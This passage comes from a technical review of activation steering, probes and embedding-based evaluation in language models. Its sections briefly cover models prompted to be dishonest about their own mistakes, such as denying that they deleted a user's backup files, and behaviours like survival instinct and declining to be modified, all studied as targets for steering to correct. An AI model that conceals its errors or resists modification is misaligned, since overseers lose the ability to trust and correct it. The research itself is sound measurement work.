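If similar vectors have similar effects, a vector for one behaviour should also change other behaviours whose vectors resemble it. Raj tested this by steering one behaviour and scoring another. Seven behaviours gave 42 ordered pairs, and Raj tested each pair at seven depths in four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, for a total of 1,176 measurements. Raj steered with a relative norm of 0.20 every time and measured how much the probability of the target answer changed in a two-choice question.

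The cosine similarity between two behaviours' vectors had a rank correlation of 0.290 with the effect that steering one behaviour had on the other, averaged over the 28 combinations of model and depth. This correlation is unlikely to be due to chance. Raj recalculated it under all 5,040 assignments of the behaviour labels and got a p-value of 0.000198, or 1 in 5,040, so no other assignment gave a correlation as strong as the true one.

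When Raj ignored the signs and compared only magnitudes, the correlation fell to 0.042, indistinguishable from zero. Knowing that two vectors point in similar directions helps a little in predicting whether steering one behaviour will raise or lower the other, but how strongly they align, in either direction, doesn't help predict the size of the effect.

Under the first-order formula, two very similar vectors can have different effects on the same behaviour. Suppose the vector for behaviour B has a cosine of 0.15 with B's gradient, as Luo and colleagues' CAA vector did, and the vector for behaviour A has a cosine of 0.9 with B's vector. The component of A's vector along B's vector contributes 0.9 × 0.15, or about 0.14, to its cosine with the gradient, and the remaining component can contribute anything from −0.43 to 0.43. A's vector could therefore affect behaviour B more strongly than B's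 own vector does, or push it in the opposite direction.

Those are extreme cases. If the rest of A pointed in a random direction, it would contribute almost nothing, and the cosine would predict the effect of steering well. Raj's weak correlation suggests that these remaining parts often matter, though measurement noise probably weakens the correlation too. The average transfer was about 3.6 percentage points at 42% of the model's depth and only 0.6 to 1.6 points at the other depths, and such small changes are hard to rank reliably.

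The cosine similarity between A and B is the same in both directions, so it can't predict whether steering A will change B more than steering B changes A.

### Activation shifts as evidence after the fact

The most favourable evidence about measured shifts comes from work on persona vectors, which are mean-difference vectors for character traits. *Persona Vectors in Games* (2026) describes how to build one for altruism in Qwen2.5-7B. GPT-4.1-mini rates each response in a pair from 0 to 100 for the trait, and the researchers keep the pairs in which the positive response scores at least 50 and the negative one scores below 50. They average the activations over each response, then take the mean difference between the positive and negative responses.

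Chen and colleagues, who introduced persona vectors in 2025, reported that when fine-tuning shifted a model's activations along a persona vector, the shift correlated with a judge's rating of how strongly the model's text showed the trait. This is better evidence than a shift caused by steering, because fine-tuning doesn't add the vector directly, so the activations might not have moved along it. The correlation shows that the vector can help detect a trait that training has changed, but not that adding the vector would produce the same change.

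The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes a related use, in which the projection onto the vector at the last token of the prompt predicts how strongly the trait will appear in the reply. This prediction could also work even if the vector steers the model poorly. For example, the activations may encode a prompt's request for flattery, and a model that follows the request will write a flattering reply.

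Hundia and colleagues tested whether such projections can identify successful steering in individual replies. They ran each steered output through the model again without steering and checked which side of the midpoint between the positive and negative training means its activation fell on. In multiple-choice tests, this matched the model's answer almost perfectly for three behaviours, with a Matthews correlation (0 for chance, 1 for perfect agreement) of 0.92 or more wherever they could calculate it. For survival instinct and sycophancy, the correlation was between −0.07 and 0.30.

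The successes were for behaviours with a d′ of about 5 to 10, and the failures for those with a d′ of about 2. The test was also fairly easy, because the text that the model reread included the chosen answer letter.

For free text, the projection predicted whether a reply would show the behaviour at near-chance levels for most behaviours, models and ways of building the vector. Most of the high scores came from cases where every reply showed the behaviour, so there were no failures to detect. Even vectors with a d′ as high as 29 didn't reliably distinguish successful replies from unsuccessful ones. Hundia and colleagues built these vectors from activations before the reply began, and groups that are well separated at that point may not be separated in the text that follows.

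This is compatible with Chen and colleagues' result, which compares fine-tuned models rather than individual replies from a steered model. But it means we can't use a correlation between models to confirm that steering worked in a single reply.

### Why the correlations differ so much

The studies compare different things, so their results aren't competing estimates of one correlation:

| Study | What varies | Outcome | Result |
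|---|---|---|---|
| Braun and colleagues | 36 behaviours | Logit difference | Significant rank correlations |
| Hundia and colleagues | 22 layers | Answer choice | Top layer recovers 83% of best gain |
| Hundia and colleagues | 22 layers | Rated free text | Top layer recovers 33–89% |
| Khan and colleagues | SAE features | Refusal phrases in free text | ρ from −0.55 to about 0 |
| Raju | 35–69 embedding models | Probe accuracy | ρ = 0.89–0.97 |
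| Raj | Pairs of behaviours | Answer probability | ρ = 0.29 with signs, 0.04 without |

A correlation is easier to find when the cases differ greatly. If a predictor has a correlation of 0.8 with the effect of steering, reducing the predictor's spread to a quarter of the original, with the same amount of noise, lowers the correlation to about 0.32. Braun and colleagues' datasets range from behaviours that respond strongly to ones that barely respond, and Raju's models range from well organised to poorly organised for the task. Khan and colleagues compare features that have already passed two tests of relevance, which probably makes a correlation harder to find.

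How well d′ predicts the effect of steering also depends on the outcome measured, and Hundia and colleagues' results allow a rough comparison. In their multiple-choice tests, the three behaviours with a high d′ gained an average of 48 percentage points at the best layer, against 20 for the two with a low d′. This fits Braun and colleagues' finding. In free text, with vectors averaged over the response, the two high-d′ behaviours gained an average of 0.56 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the three low-d′ behaviours gained 0.53. Five behaviours are too few for a firm conclusion, and some had little room to improve. Still, for free text, d′ seems to have helped to choose layers but not to predict which behaviours would respond best.

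The size of the effect to be predicted also depends on the layer. Braun and colleagues worked at layer 13 of Llama 2 7B Chat, following earlier steering studies, and Raj's search later chose layer 13 for five of seven behaviours in the same model. Raj's transfer experiment instead weighted seven depths equally, and at six of them steering one behaviour hardly changed the others. In Khan and colleagues' experiments, the correlation in Gemma-2-9B weakened from −0.546 about halfway through the network to −0.327 near the end, where 46% of the features never reached the refusal threshold. A forecast tested only at layers where steering works well may therefore seem more reliable than it would be for someone who doesn't yet know which layers those are.

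## Embedding similarity in debiased word vectors and in generated text

Several years before activation steering, researchers trying to remove gender bias from word embeddings found that geometric scores did not always match behaviour. A word embedding gives each word the same vector in every sentence, and words that occur in similar contexts get similar vectors.

### Removing a gender direction from word vectors

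In 2016, Bolukbasi and colleagues proposed measuring a word's gender bias by its projection onto the difference between the vectors for "he" and "she":

bias(w) = w · (he − she)

In 2016, Bolukbasi and colleagues debiased word embeddings by setting the projection onto a gender direction to zero for every word that isn't gendered by definition (so for "nurse" but not for "mother"). In 2018, Zhao and colleagues instead trained new embeddings that concentrated gender in one coordinate, which users could drop. Both methods greatly reduced this projection without hurting performance on standard word-similarity tests.

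Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, looked for gender information in the rest of the vector. They took the 500 most male-biased and 500 most female-biased words by the original score and grouped their debiased vectors into two clusters without using the male and female labels. They also trained a classifier on 1,000 biased words and tested it on 4,000 others. In a third test, they counted how many of each word's nearest neighbours had originally been male-biased and correlated this count with the word's original bias.

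| Test | Bolukbasi: before | Bolukbasi: after | Zhao: standard training | Zhao: debiased training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clusters match gender | 99.9% | 92.5% | 100% | 85.6% |
| Classifier accuracy | 98.3% | 88.9% | 98.7% | 96.5% |
| Neighbour correlation, all words | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.77 | 0.74 |
| Neighbour correlation, professions | 0.75 | 0.61 | 0.82 | 0.79 |

Guessing would give 50% in the first two tests, so most of the gender information remained in the debiased vectors. Female and male first names also kept significantly different associations with family and career words, and with arts, maths and science words.

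For example, suppose "nurse" has the vector (−1, 2), "receptionist" has (−1, 1.8) and "captain" has (1, −2), where the first coordinate is the projection onto the gender direction. Deleting that coordinate leaves 2, 1.8 and −2. The projection score is now zero for all three words, but "nurse" is still close to "receptionist" and far from "captain".

These results show that the projection score missed most of the bias in the embeddings, but not that an application would use what remained. Gonen and Goldberg plausibly argue that a program for sorting CVs could pick up this remaining bias, but they didn't build one.

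### Whether embedding bias tracks bias in applications

Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020), in *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, did build applications. They measured embedding bias with the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT), which starts from a score for each word:

s(w) = mean cosine with male words − mean cosine with female words

If "salary" has a mean cosine of 0.5 with the male words and 0.3 with the female words, its score is 0.2. WEAT takes the average score of one group of words, such as career words, subtracts the average of another, such as family words, and divides the difference by the standard deviation of the scores across both groups.

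They made more and less biased versions of each embedding, either by removing sentences from the training data or by moving the vectors after training. They trained applications on each version. One worked out which person a pronoun refers to, and others detected hate speech in English or Spanish tweets. They measured an application's bias as the gap in its precision or recall between groups, for example between sentences that match job stereotypes and sentences that reverse them.

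No relationship held across all the experiments. For pronouns, WEAT correlated moderately with application bias in word2vec embeddings but showed no significant correlation in fastText embeddings. For recall in English hate-speech detection, the correlation was positive among embeddings altered after training and negative among those altered through their training data.

Katô and Miyao (2024), in *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings*, objected that the two scores often measured different biases. For example, one standard WEAT list concerns maths and the arts, while the pronoun test concerns jobs. When they took the WEAT words from the pronoun test, the rank correlations between the scores rose from between −0.22 and 0.11 with the standard lists to between 0.83 and 0.91.

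This is a serious objection to the original result, though the matched lists may not be the whole explanation. Katô and Miyao also used lists derived from the same words to choose which biases to strengthen or weaken in the embeddings. In the unmatched experiments, they may have changed job stereotypes too little for any score to track the effect.

Matching the words also didn't help much with gender bias in hate-speech detection, where the WEAT correlations stayed between −0.14 and 0.33. Katô and Miyao suggest that resolving a pronoun depends on associations between individual words, as WEAT does, whereas a tweet can contain a hateful word without being hate speech. Even for pronouns, an embedding with a WEAT score of zero produced a performance gap of about 0.1, so an application could be biased even when WEAT found no bias in its embedding.

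### Later results from language models

Bias scores for language models also depend on the test material. *Measuring Fairness with Biased Rulers* (2021) reports that scores disagreed when researchers changed the sentence templates or the choice of embedding, and that they did not correlate with unfair outcomes in applications. In *Choose Your Lenses* (2022), a strong correlation between internal and application bias fell to r² = 0.025 when the internal score came from a different dataset. Cao, Pruksachatkun and colleagues compared 19 models in *On the Intrinsic and Extrinsic Fairness Evaluation Metrics for Contextualized Language Representations* (2022) and found that internal and application scores did not necessarily correlate, even after correcting for such mismatches.

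Two newer studies are more favourable. *Bias after Prompting* (Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues, 2025) measured bias throughout as how much more often a model links a pronoun to a given occupation when the pronoun is male. Across 40 occupations, the biases before and after adding task prompts correlated at 0.94 or higher in each of four models of 7 to 70 billion parameters. This means that the pattern across occupations persisted, but the size of the bias could still change. In Llama 3 70B, the average size fell from 22% to 10% after adding a prompt without examples.

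Arzaghi, Dehghanpour Farashah and colleagues (2025), in *Let's Unlearn Stereotypes Before Decision-Making*, tested an intervention rather than a correlation. They trained three open models to give "women" and "men" more equal probabilities as answers to questions such as who struggles to repay loans. Classifiers built on these models then made fairer decisions about credit, employment and income in most settings. However, both studies measured "intrinsic" bias through token probabilities or choices, so they provide little evidence about scores computed from embeddings.

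In other recent work, models' associations did not carry over into their decisions. Abdullah X (2026), in *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage*, asked eight models to guess social status from Chilean surnames, then had them score otherwise identical applicants. Gemini 3.6 Flash rated elite surnames 62 percentage points more likely to be high-status than common ones, yet its decisions were practically the same for both. Across the models, the correlation between association and decision bias was 0.20 (p = 0.63). Eight models are too few to estimate a correlation well, and most of the decision effects were so close to zero that there was little to predict. The large gap between association and decision within single models is better evidence than the correlation. *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (2026) found a similar gap in Gemma-3-12B-IT, which made equal credit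 decisions for Black and white names although its activations separated the two groups until the penultimate layer.

Behavioural tests of bias can also conflict with one another. In Kumar, Gupta and colleagues' *Redirected, Not Removed* (2026), GPT-5.4-mini made the stereotypical choice in every decision question it answered but in only 57% of sentence completions, so no single embedding score could match both results.

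### Comparing steered text with a reference

Steering researchers now also use embeddings to compare generated text with a reference text. They turn the steered model's finished reply into a vector with a separate encoder model, then compute its cosine similarity with the reference text's vector. Steering doesn't change the encoder, so the score can change only if the reply does. This removes the main problem with measuring activation shifts after steering, but the text can still change without the behaviour changing.

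In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026) used embedding similarity to check a judge model's ratings. They gave Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct a malicious system prompt that made it either dishonest about its own mistakes or dismissive of upset users, then tried to undo the effect by steering at each of its 80 layers. They compared the steered text with what the same model wrote, unsteered, under a benign system prompt.

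For dishonesty, they compared the replies sentence by sentence:

1. Match each sentence in the steered reply to the most similar sentence in the reference and average the cosines (precision).
2. Do the same from the reference to the steered reply (recall).
3. Combine the two averages as F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

With a precision of 0.7 and a recall of 0.6, F1 is 0.65. Recall matters here because every sentence in a reply can match the reference well even if the reply leaves out the admission. For dismissiveness, they used one cosine similarity between the two whole replies, reasoning that compassion builds up over a reply, while individual sentences can be true or false.

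Both scores picked out about the same layers as the judge:

| Model and behaviour | Layers with highest similarity | Judge's best layer |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B, dishonesty | 23–26 | 26 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, dismissiveness | about 29 | 29 |
| Qwen3.6-27B, both | about 30–40 | 32 |

Adding a fixed vector at these layers in Llama raised the judge's honesty rating from 24 to 75 out of 100 and its compassion rating from 25 to 78. The reference replies scored 93 for honesty and 81 for compassion. The steered replies were also much closer to the reference than the unsteered malicious replies were.

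This agreement makes it unlikely that the judge's preference for these layers was merely a quirk. But agreeing on the best layer is easier than agreeing on individual replies, because steering at a poor layer may leave the malicious reply mostly intact or damage the text, and either would lower both scores. Herbster and colleagues also take the agreement as evidence of a "genuine representational shift", which goes too far. The encoder processes only the finished text, so the result supports a claim about what the model wrote.

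### How a denial can outscore a confession

Suppose the reference is an honest admission, "I deleted your backup files last night", and we compare two replies with it using only word counts, with one coordinate per word.

| Reply | Words shared with reference | Cosine |
|---|---|---|
| "I never deleted your backup files last night" | 7 | 0.94 |
| "Yesterday evening I erased those backups" | 1 | 0.15 |

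Similarity based on word counts can score a lie far higher than an honest paraphrase. Modern encoders are much better at recognising paraphrases, but they often make the same mistake. In *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings*, Cao (2025) compared the sentence "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity" with a close paraphrase and with its negation. Eight of nine encoders placed the negation closer to the original, and the ninth gave a tie. One of the eight gave the negation a similarity of 0.94 and the paraphrase 0.82.

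Cao then negated sentences from a standard set of pairs that people had rated for similarity. Averaged over the encoders, a sentence was closer to its own negation than to its partner in 99% of the pairs rated very different, and in 52% of the pairs rated 0.6 to 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1. The partner was usually closer only in the most similar pairs, in 77% of cases. Cosine similarity rose with the human ratings overall, so the encoders captured a good deal of meaning, but topic and wording affected similarity more than negation did.

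Sentences with opposite meanings can also have very similar embeddings. "Evidence of tumour" and "No evidence of tumour" had cosine similarities of 0.80, 0.87 and 0.96 in the three encoders tested in *Evaluating Open-Weight Large Language Models for Structured Data Extraction* (2025). In *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026), two versions of a long sentence about research grants differed only in the words "very well" and had a cosine similarity of 0.96. Negating one version raised the similarity to 0.98.

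Encoders do respond to negation, but differences in wording can swamp that response. *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals* (2026) points out that sentences with reversed meaning usually keep most of the original words, while faithful restatements don't. In naturally written examples, the average word overlap (shared words divided by all distinct words) was about 0.72 for reversals and 0.06 for restatements. When the test sentences had equal overlap, reversing the meaning moved the embedding more than restating it in 29 of 36 comparisons. Nobody controls the wording of a steered model's replies, so differences in wording remain a problem in practice.

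The choice of encoder can help with negation. *A Comprehensive Taxonomy of Negation for NLP and Neural Retrievers* (2025) compares 20 retrieval models and finds that all those that turn each text into a single vector, except Sentence-T5, did badly on every kind of negation. Late-interaction models, which keep a vector for each token and compare the two texts token by token, did well. So did nearly all cross-encoders, which process both texts together and output a score. Another option is to train the encoder on negated sentences, and *This is not correct! Negation-aware Evaluation of Language Generation Systems* (2023) does this to build an encoder for evaluating generated text.

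In long replies, one decisive sentence also has little effect on the score. If a ten-sentence reply's embedding is the average of ten perpendicular sentence vectors of equal length, replacing one vector with its exact opposite still leaves a cosine of 0.8 between the original and changed replies. Sentence matching doesn't solve this, because nine sentences match perfectly and the tenth has a best match of 0, which gives an F1 of 0.9.

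### When similarity to a reference is informative

Embedding similarity works best when there is a known answer to compare against and the text contains little else. *From Small to Large* (2026) compares twelve language models' final answers on medical exam questions with the answer key. Embedding similarity separated the answers a judge accepted from those it rejected with an AUROC of 0.84 to 0.88, depending on the model. Plain word overlap did nearly as well, at 0.79 to 0.88, which suggests much of the signal was in the wording. For the models' attempts to reconstruct the exam questions, which are longer texts, the AUROC for embeddings was only 0.70 to 0.76.

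Similarity should also be useful when steering is meant to change something that runs through the whole reply, such as its topic, style or compassion. It suits Herbster and colleagues' honesty test for a different reason. An honest reply had to disclose a particular failure, such as a security flaw missed in a code review, which requires words that an evasive reply can avoid. They compared replies to the same prompt, so a shared topic couldn't explain why some layers scored higher than others.

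Embedding similarity is a poor measure when the desired and undesired replies can use nearly the same words, as when a model agrees or declines to be modified, or confirms or denies a mistake. It can also give a good reply a low score, since the reply may look nothing like the reference. Researchers can check for both problems before steering by scoring unsteered good and bad replies against the reference, including good ones in different words and bad ones made by negating a single sentence. If the scores overlap heavily, similarity won't show whether steering worked. When the behaviour is a single act, such as an agent deleting a file, it is simpler to count how often the agent does it.

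## Whether the direction that detects a concept best also steers it best

A linear probe scores an activation by taking its dot product with a vector of weights, one for each entry in the activation. Because the two vectors have the same number of entries, researchers can also add the weights to the residual stream as a steering vector, and ITI includes this as an option. But the weights that separate two groups best can point along a direction in which the groups hardly differ, so a probe that separates true from false answers almost perfectly may not be a good choice for making a model more truthful.

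### Why classifiers favour low-noise directions

Suppose activations have two coordinates, and the mean activation for texts with a concept differs from the mean for texts without it by (2, 0.2). Within each group, the coordinates have standard deviations of 1 and 0.1. The group means are therefore two standard deviations apart on both coordinates, so each coordinate alone separates the groups equally well. But a difference of 1 in the second coordinate is much stronger evidence than a difference of 1 in the first, because the second coordinate almost never varies that much within a group.

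The best linear classifier corrects for this. If both groups are normally distributed with the same covariance matrix Σ, its weights are

w = Σ⁻¹Δμ

where Δμ is the mean difference. When the noise in one coordinate is unrelated to the noise in the other, the formula divides each coordinate's difference by its variance, which here gives (2/1, 0.2/0.01) = (2, 20). This direction has a d′ of 2.83 and an AUROC of 0.98, against 2.02 and 0.92 for the mean difference.

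The order can reverse for steering. A step of length 1 along the probe direction moves the first coordinate by only 0.1, about a tenth as far as the same step along the mean difference. If the later layers compute the answer from the first coordinate, a step along the probe direction must be ten times as long to have the same effect, but if they compute it from the second coordinate, the probe direction is better by the same factor. Which direction steers better depends on the gradient of the behaviour, and the labelled activations used to train a classifier contain no information about that gradient.

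A classifier can put weight on a coordinate that has nothing to do with the concept. For example, if one coordinate contains the concept plus noise and another contains only the same noise, subtracting the second from the first cancels the noise and improves detection. Steering with those weights also changes the second coordinate, which has no effect on the concept and may disturb something else.

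### Directions between the probe and the mean difference

Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested these two directions and a series of others between them. They add a constant λ to every variance before dividing:

w(λ) ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹Δμ

I is the identity matrix. With λ at 0, this is the probe above, and as λ grows the correction for noise fades until only the mean difference remains. In the two-coordinate example, a λ of 0.1 gives a direction halfway between the axes:

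| λ | Direction | AUROC | Movement of first coordinate per unit step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (2, 20) | 0.98 | 0.10 |
| 0.1 | (1, 1) | 0.94 | 0.71 |
| very large | (2, 0.2) | 0.92 | 0.995 |

With real activations, some λ is necessary anyway. Activations have thousands of coordinates, more than there are training examples, so the examples don't vary at all along many directions, and we can't divide by a variance of zero. Sadeghi and Becker state λ as a multiple of τ, the average within-group variance per coordinate.

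The experiments used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B-it, each at a layer slightly before the middle. The truthfulness data were TruthfulQA questions paired with true or false answers, and the sentiment data were positive and negative Yelp reviews. Detection was measured by AUROC on held-out examples. The same 14 directions were used for steering at a fixed off-target KL divergence, measured on 200 neutral sentences.

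Detection was best near λ = τ in all six combinations of model and concept, with AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.98. AUROCs fell to 0.60 to 0.89 at the mean difference. Steering was strongest much nearer the mean difference, at λ between 10τ and 316τ.

Steering with the probe instead of the mean difference weakens the effect more for some concepts than for others. For truthfulness, the direction at λ = τ had 21% of the mean difference's effect in Llama, 25% in Qwen and 64% in Gemma. For sentiment, the best probe had 99–111% of the mean difference's effect, but an intermediate direction beat the mean difference by 27–56% on new reviews.

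Gemma's mean-difference vector for truthfulness is the clearest case of a poor detector that steers. Its AUROC was only 0.60, yet it moved the truthfulness score almost as far as Qwen's vector, which had the largest effect of the three. A researcher who screened candidate vectors by AUROC would have discarded Gemma's.

The probe direction steers truthfulness weakly in Llama and Qwen mostly because of its angle to the mean difference. Across the three models and two concepts, the cosine between the direction at λ = τ and the mean difference was 0.25 to 0.46, and at the fixed KL its push could be only 1.3 to 1.5 times as long as the mean difference's. If only the part along the mean difference mattered, the probe direction would have about 33–63% of the mean difference's effect. This calculation reproduced the shape of the steering curve well, with correlations of 0.91 or more over the 14 directions.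 It underestimated the probe's effect in Gemma and for sentiment, so other parts of the probe direction must also steer there.

### How far the result extends

Sadeghi and Becker repeated the comparison at ten depths in each model. In 59 of the 60 combinations of layer, model and concept, the best steering directions lay closer to the mean difference than the best probes did. The exception was truthfulness at layer 4 of Llama, where the mean difference didn't steer at all. They counted every direction within one standard error of the top as "best", and in four of the 59 cases the range of best steering directions overlapped the range of best probes. The 60 combinations share three models and two datasets, so they are far from independent, but the result doesn't depend on a lucky choice of layer.

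The size of the gap is less stable. In the main sentiment experiment, the probe read up to 120 words of a review, while the steering prompt contained the first 24 words followed by "Overall, the experience was". When Sadeghi and Becker used the same texts for both, the results changed a good deal:

| Concept | Model | Effect at λ = τ relative to mean difference | Same, with matched texts |
|---|---|---|---|
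| Truthfulness | Llama | 0.21 | 0.29 |
| Truthfulness | Qwen | 0.25 | 0.19 |
| Truthfulness | Gemma | 0.64 | 1.30 |
| Sentiment | Llama | 0.76 | 0.22 |
| Sentiment | Qwen | 0.79 | 0.34 |
| Sentiment | Gemma | 1.00 | 0.54 |

With matched texts, sentiment looks much more like truthfulness. The figures probably exaggerate the change, because λ = τ was no longer the best probe for sentiment. In Llama, detection now peaked at 32τ, much nearer the mean difference, and that direction presumably steers better than the one at τ. In Gemma, the truthfulness result reversed, mainly because the mean difference lost two thirds of its effect without the prompt's instruction to answer literally and only when certain. In all six cases, the best steering direction still lay closer to the mean difference than the best probe did, so I would trust that ordering more than any particular percentage.

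All these steering effects are likelihood margins, measured without having the models generate text. For truthfulness, Sadeghi and Becker measured how much steering raised the log-probability of a true answer relative to that of the most likely false one. For sentiment, they compared eight positive words with eight negative ones as the next word. Steering with the mean difference raised the truthfulness margin by 0.33 to 0.60, which multiplies the odds of the true answer by 1.4 to 1.8. If the false answer was twice as probable before steering, it was still more probable afterwards.

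The doses were also very small, with an off-target KL between 0.001 and 0.003, while Luo and colleagues steered at about 0.1. The ordering held at up to four times the dose, but that is still weak compared with steering that visibly changes a reply.

Detection also transferred to another model better than steering did. Sadeghi and Becker fitted linear maps between the models' activations on neutral text and used them to transfer directions. A transferred probe kept 81–91% of the above-chance AUROC of the target model's own probe, while a transferred mean-difference steering vector had 44–93% of the effect of the target's own. AUROC overstates how well the probes transferred, because a probe with near-ceiling AUROC can lose a third of its d′ and still keep about 85% of its above-chance AUROC. Measured by d′, the probes kept 65–79% and did better than the steering vectors in 9 of 12 cases,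 compared with 11 when measured by AUROC. Some of the steering loss may also come from the maps, which fitted the concept texts poorly.

### A test on generated answers

In another experiment, Sadeghi and Becker let the models write answers to 4,000 factual questions from the PopQA dataset, such as who directed a film. The prompt allowed "I don't know". They took one greedy answer and five random samples per question and checked them against a list of accepted answers. If none of the six was correct, they called a wrong greedy answer uncertain when at most two of the five samples repeated it, and confident when at least four did.

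They built a mean difference between questions with no correct answer among the six and questions with at least one. Adding it made the models abstain more, mostly where they had been uncertain:

| Increase in "I don't know", percentage points | Llama | Qwen | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertain errors, mean difference | 44 | 30 | 18 |
| Uncertain errors, probe direction | 32 | 28 | 18 |
| Uncertain errors, random direction | 7 | 9 | 1 |
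| Confident errors, mean difference | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| Correct answers, mean difference | 7 | 3 | 1 |

This is good evidence that the mean difference changed what the models wrote, since a random vector with the same off-target KL changed it much less. It is weaker evidence that probes make poor steering vectors, because the probe direction did clearly worse only in Llama. One reason may be that the best probe for this concept lay between 3τ and 32τ, already partway to the mean difference.

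The vector seems to control willingness to answer rather than knowledge. The model had already abstained on 68–92% of the questions in the vector's "no correct answer" group, so the vector largely points from answering towards abstaining. Where the greedy answer was wrong but a sampled answer was right, the vector corrected only 3–11% of answers, compared with 6–9% for a random direction.

The probe was more useful for deciding when to steer. When Sadeghi and Becker added the mean difference only to questions that the probe flagged, Llama lost 2% of its correct answers to abstention instead of 7% and kept 65% of the gain on uncertain errors. In all three models, this increased abstention on uncertain errors more than steering every question weakly enough to lose the same share of correct answers (29 points against 25, 25 against 12, and 17 against 15). A simpler rule based on the entropy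 of the first answer token, which measures how spread out its probabilities are, did better than the probe in Llama and worse in Qwen.

### Detection and steering across methods

*AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), a larger comparison, scored free text from the start. It tested methods on 500 concepts in the instruction-tuned versions of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, at two layers each. For detection, each method had to distinguish texts with a concept from texts without it, including texts that used a related word in another sense. For steering, the model answered ordinary instructions in up to 128 tokens, and a judge model gave each reply a combined score from 0 to 2. The study used half of the instructions to choose the steering strength separately for each method and concept, then scored replies to the other half.

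| Method | Detection AUROC | Steering score |
|---|---|---|
| Mean difference | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| ReFT-r1 (trained for both tasks) | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| SAE feature chosen by AUROC | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Supervised steering vector | 0.912 | 0.026 |
| Linear artificial tomography | 0.712 | 0.127 |
| SAE feature chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
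| Principal component | 0.652 | 0.105 |

The linear probe detected concepts as well as the mean difference did, but its steering score was only 41% as high. It also steered worse than SAE features chosen by their labels, though those features were far worse at detection. Across the nine methods, the rank correlation between detection and steering scores is 0.33, which is too weak to mean much with so few methods.

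The supervised steering vector had the lowest score, even though Wu and colleagues trained it to raise the probability of texts that contain the concept, which is closer to steering than anything a probe learns. ReFT-r1 combined that kind of training with detection and did much better. Learning a direction from likelihoods can therefore work, but it doesn't guarantee a good result in free text.

High detection scores were also easy to get. A classifier that only counted the words in each text reached an AUROC of 0.914 without using the model's activations. An AUROC of 0.94 on this test is therefore weak evidence of what the model represents, let alone of what would steer it.

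Probes don't always steer worse than other methods. In *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection*, Liu, Wang and Zou (2026) steered two smaller or older models on three free-text tasks. One of these, the knowledge-conflict task, tests which of two conflicting sources of information the model follows.

| Success rate, % | Unsteered | CAA | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, knowledge conflicts | 38.1 | 63.6 | 65.4 |
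| Llama-2-7B, sentiment | 38.2 | 45.0 | 47.6 |
| Llama-2-7B, detoxification | 62.8 | 67.9 | 71.4 |
| Gemma-2-2B, knowledge conflicts | 41.1 | 60.3 | 42.4 |
| Gemma-2-2B, sentiment | 38.5 | 42.5 | 44.8 |
| Gemma-2-2B, detoxification | 62.5 | 70.8 | 63.5 |

The probe did better than CAA in four of the six cases, by 2 to 3 points each time. Where it did worse, it had almost no effect, while CAA worked well. This makes probes the riskier choice, at least in these two models. The results fit the two-coordinate example, in which the probe direction can be better or worse depending on what the later layers use.

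### Features that respond to a concept and features that produce it

An SAE feature has separate vectors for detection and steering. The encoder weights determine how active the feature is on a given text, and researchers steer by adding the decoder direction to the residual stream. People usually choose a feature by the texts that activate it, which is evidence about the encoder.

In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) score a feature's detection and steering separately. They multiply the feature's decoder direction by the unembedding matrix and list the 20 tokens it promotes most. The input score is the share of the feature's most activating tokens that appear on this list. For the output score, they amplify the feature while the model reads the neutral prompt "In my experience," and measure the probability of the top-ranked token from the list, with a small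 penalty if that token ranks low in the vocabulary.

In one example, a layer 8 feature that is active on the word "primary" had an input score of 0.82 and an output score of almost zero. Moderate steering with it had no visible effect, and strong steering made the model repeat "school", as if the previous word had been "primary". A layer 22 feature that promotes the token "hair" had an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81. Steering with it produced a fluent sentence about a girl with messy hair.

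In samples of 100 features per layer from Gemma-2-2B and 9B, features in the first half of the network mostly had high input scores and output scores near zero. The pattern reversed in the last third, and few features scored highly on both. When Arad and colleagues kept only features with high output scores, the number of listed tokens in a short steered text rose from about 0.5 to between 1.1 and 1.4. Random subsets of the same size showed no such gain. Some of this gain is expected because the output score and the outcome are based on the same tokens, the score at the next position and the outcome over the next 20.

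They therefore also repeated the AxBench steering test on Gemma-2-9B, where a judge rates the text:

| SAE steering score | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Published AxBench result | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| Repeat without filtering | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| Repeat, output score of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |

Arad and colleagues report that filtering features gives a two- to threefold improvement over the published scores, but the gain over their own unfiltered features is smaller, at 1.9-fold at layer 20 and 1.2-fold at layer 31. Filtering also removes the concepts whose features fail, while the other methods in AxBench were tested on all of them. The output score is useful for predicting which features will steer, but these results don't show that SAEs would match the other methods on a fixed list of concepts.

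Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, partly rebut AxBench and give detection a larger role. They matched SAE features in Gemma-2-9B to the tags on Stack Exchange posts, such as "baseball", by testing how well the share of tokens on which a feature is active predicts the tag. For each forum, they kept the 50 best matches among features that passed a threshold for Arad and colleagues' output score. For tags from several forums, these features steered about as well as AxBench's reference result for LoRA, a light form of fine-tuning, but less well than prompting.

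Removing the output score from the procedure made only a modest difference. Features chosen only for how well they detected a tag still steered towards it, which surprised Jørgensen and Hansen. Easier labels can't fully explain this, because the chosen features also steered better than random ones when both kept their original, automatically written labels.

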